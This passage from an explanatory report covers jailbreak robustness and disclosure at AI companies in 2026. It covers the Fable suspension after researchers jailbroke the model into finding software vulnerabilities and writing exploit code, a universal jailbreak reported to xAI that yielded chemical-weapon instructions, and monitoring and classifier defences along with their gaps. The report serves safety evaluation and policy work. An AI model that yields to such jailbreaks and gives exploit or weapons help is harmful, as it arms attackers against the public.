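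These accounts are compatible, but they show that total hours are a poor measure of red-teaming, because a specialist team can find more in a few hours than less skilled people find in weeks. OpenAI also uses automated attackers, and it extended GPT-5.6's classifiers to cover the universal jailbreaks those attackers found.

A weakness can return when a company retrains a classifier or replaces the model that the classifier protects. OpenAI therefore reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, a practice called regression testing, and its safety overview says it did so for Astra. FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 showed that a new release doesn't automatically remove old weaknesses.

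### A weakness that took Fable offline

The best public record of a company repairing its safeguards under pressure comes from Fable's suspension in June 2026. Three days after the model launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic shut the model off for everyone because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

Weaknesses in Fable's safeguards led to the government's order. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took its findings to the administration the night before the order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately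 fix the jailbreak and disable access.

The classifier that Anthropic added to block the technique had a price, because it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

People still disagree about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached capabilities that threatened national security. Anthropic tested what the report demonstrated, while officials may have worried about what else the technique could make possible.

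The suspension is poor evidence that Fable's safeguards were worse than its competitors'. Fable did far better than Gemini and Grok in FAR.AI's tests a month later, yet those two stayed on the market. But the suspension did show that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak.

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it.

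A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other features. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious at the time if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would probably score 0 too. Anthropic therefore has a stake in how the scale treats capability gain, although the principle is reasonable. CNAS proposes a similar assessment that also covers whether a jailbreak works only for single questions or throughout an agent's long task. By that measure, the UK institute made its jailbreak more serious in its two extra days of work.

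### Does investment explain the gap?

Davies argued in December 2025 that companies' targeted investment had mattered much more to safeguards than model capability, although a smarter model might be expected to see through more tricks. His evidence includes a competition with Gray Swan in which people attacked many models. He compared each model's resistance with its score on the GPQA science questions.

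More capable models, as measured by GPQA scores, resisted somewhat better, but differences in those scores accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).

A low R² doesn't show that investment explains the other 90% of the variation. Some of that variation could be chance, and GPQA may measure the relevant abilities badly (Davies himself calls it a flawed benchmark). The comparison also doesn't measure what each company invested.

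Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more convincing. Davies's team found one model much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms. Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused far more of the dangerous biology prompts in SecureBio's retest after Google began blocking requests at the API. These cases show that targeted work can greatly improve robustness without a more capable model, but not how much work each company has done.

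Companies publish little that would explain why similar safeguards work better at some laboratories. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before Fable's launch by moving staff from other teams. OpenAI reports the share of its computing power used for safety reasoning, so the two companies' figures don't show which invests more.

Timm and colleagues argue that companies could prevent the weaknesses FAR.AI found by using publicly described methods that competitors already run in production. If so, Google and xAI could catch up without a scientific breakthrough. The argument is plausible, since two models resisted all 1,500 attacks, but FAR.AI didn't add the missing defences to Gemini or Grok and repeat the test.

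Published descriptions of a safeguard omit much of what makes it work, such as the provider's training data and its collection of past attacks. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic's classifiers date from May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. A competitor that copied the design would still have to do much of that testing and improvement.

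Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term effort across several disciplines. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI reply that, given a few examples, some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both claims can be true, because patching one class of attack is much quicker than building a system that resists most classes.

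### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI has turned its argument into a pass-or-fail test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model passes if no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreaks reliably gets it to give dangerous, usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in July.

The standard comes with five recommendations:

- Monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal that it is complying before the answer does.
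- Monitor its internal activations with probes.
- Filter requests and answers independently, with filters that can read common encodings and text inside images and that take the conversation's history into account.
- Train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't switch off its safety rules.
- Test combinations of jailbreaks, and turn each successful one into a template for future tests.

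The first three measures add layers, and the last is the kind of regression testing OpenAI describes. FAR.AI bases the list on published defences and its own red-teaming experience. It doesn't estimate how many of the jailbreaks from its red-teaming each measure would stop, so a company with limited staff can't tell from the list which to adopt first.

FAR.AI stresses that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. The standard excludes attacks that adapt to a model's responses. GPT-5.5 resisted FAR.AI's fixed attacks, but according to CNAS, the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in agent tasks. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before FAR.AI's test, or the fixed attacks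 may have missed it.

A pass may also become less informative over time. The companies have seen FAR.AI's unredacted report, and any of them could train its classifiers on the attacks in it without improving much against new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as methods change, which should limit this problem if FAR.AI keeps some new attacks private until testing.

### How much do companies disclose?

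In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the evidence behind four companies' safeguards against biological misuse. Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence of robustness, though not a complete case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards. xAI said it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

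The two companies that explained their safeguards best in 2025 also did best in FAR.AI's test eleven months later. This doesn't mean that publishing makes safeguards stronger, because with only four companies it could be a coincidence, or companies that work harder on safeguards may have more to report.

Google has published more since then. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on protecting deployed models from misuse, and the company publishes safety reports on its models. But the most detailed evidence on Gemini's monitors is Kramár and colleagues' study of probes, which gives error rates for experimental designs and doesn't describe the whole production system.

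xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use, along with the model's abilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity. Meta has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of such documents. FAR.AI didn't test a Meta model, so there is no comparable result to set beside Meta's claims.

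The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a much broader range of practices. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, judged evidence collected up to 3 June.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
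| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Google gets the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, although its model did much worse in FAR.AI's test. That grade depends on whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders check its work, and a company can do both and still have weak safeguards. The overall grade is a poor guide to how well a model resists misuse because it also covers subjects such as whistleblowing and military use.

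The panel also criticizes the leading companies. The index reports that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. At Google, the panel couldn't tell which internal body could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure that linked a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

In the section on existential safety, panelists called the industry's efforts, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, "entirely inadequate". Some also questioned chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention". That objection applies to a monitor that only raises an alarm, but less to a classifier that stops an answer before it is complete.

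### What outsiders can't see

An outside tester sees only whether a model answers, so cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a hidden classifier. If the model answers a harmful request, the company may have no classifier for that harm, it may have set the threshold too high, or the attack may have fooled a good classifier, and each of these failures needs a different fix.

Gemini's results suggest that narrow coverage was part of the problem. Gemini had universal jailbreaks in all three domains where Google's API blocked none of FAR.AI's plainly worded requests, but no universal jailbreaks in biology, where the API blocked most of them. This isn't proof, because Gemini also had universal jailbreaks in chemistry, and hidden checks may have covered the other three domains too.

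Outsiders also can't confirm that a safeguard is always on. Stein-Perlman raised this doubt in 2025 even about companies whose protections seemed adequate. The information about staffing, regression tests and response teams at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the companies themselves, and a company that publishes less may be doing more than outsiders can tell.

### How could outsiders check?

Testers can learn more when a company gives them early access and technical help. Anthropic has promised selected US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with help from its staff. It also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new Fable safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That finding would be more convincing if the centre published its tests. Test conditions also affect results. OpenAI supplied the questions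 for the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the result depended partly on which questions it chose.

Independent researchers also find jailbreaks, but many have no good way to report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the channels that existed in August.

| Company and subject | Where researchers can report | Conditions |
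|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme, by application | Non-disclosure agreement that covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne, unpaid | May publish once the timing is coordinated with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme, by application | Non-disclosure agreement that covers all findings |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback and legal forms in the product | No guarantee of action |
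| SpaceXAI | Email address | Outside its bounty programme |

Anthropic and OpenAI also grade the reports themselves. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic uses an internal rubric and decides the awards at its discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that boasts of its safeguards has a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor.

Meta reportedly excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme, while the *AI Safety Index* credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. These may be different programmes, but a researcher with an urgent finding would have to work out whether they are.

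A laboratory that has an address for reports may still not answer them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Someone at xAI may have acted on it without telling him. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that a company may stay silent deliberately, because acknowledging a danger creates a record that plaintiffs could later use to show negligence.

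Temporary secrecy is justified, because attackers could use a published jailbreak until the company fixed it. The two authors object that current agreements never expire and may stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. They want researchers to be free to inform governments and other affected companies immediately, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix.

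For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, alert every affected company and set a deadline for publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. CNAS would give much of this job to the US government, which could also test each jailbreak on other companies' models. Either body would need very good security because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

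Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral, since one had his report ignored and the other runs an organisation that tests models for the companies. But their account of the agreements quotes the companies' own terms.

Testing and reporting still leave a company free to keep its internal records private. A law could require it to open them to an independent auditor, who could check:

- which products run the classifiers, and on what share of traffic;
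- how often different layers miss the same attacks;
- how long the company takes to fix a reported jailbreak;
- whether old jailbreaks still fail.

Voluntary audits are weaker because a company can abandon them. The *AI Safety Index* found that even the leading companies had weakened earlier safety pledges. Anthropic itself says that rules should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all leading developers.

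A single audit would go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed Fable's cyber classifier within three weeks of launch and its biology classifier in August, so an auditor would need a record of every classifier change as well as a test of the system.
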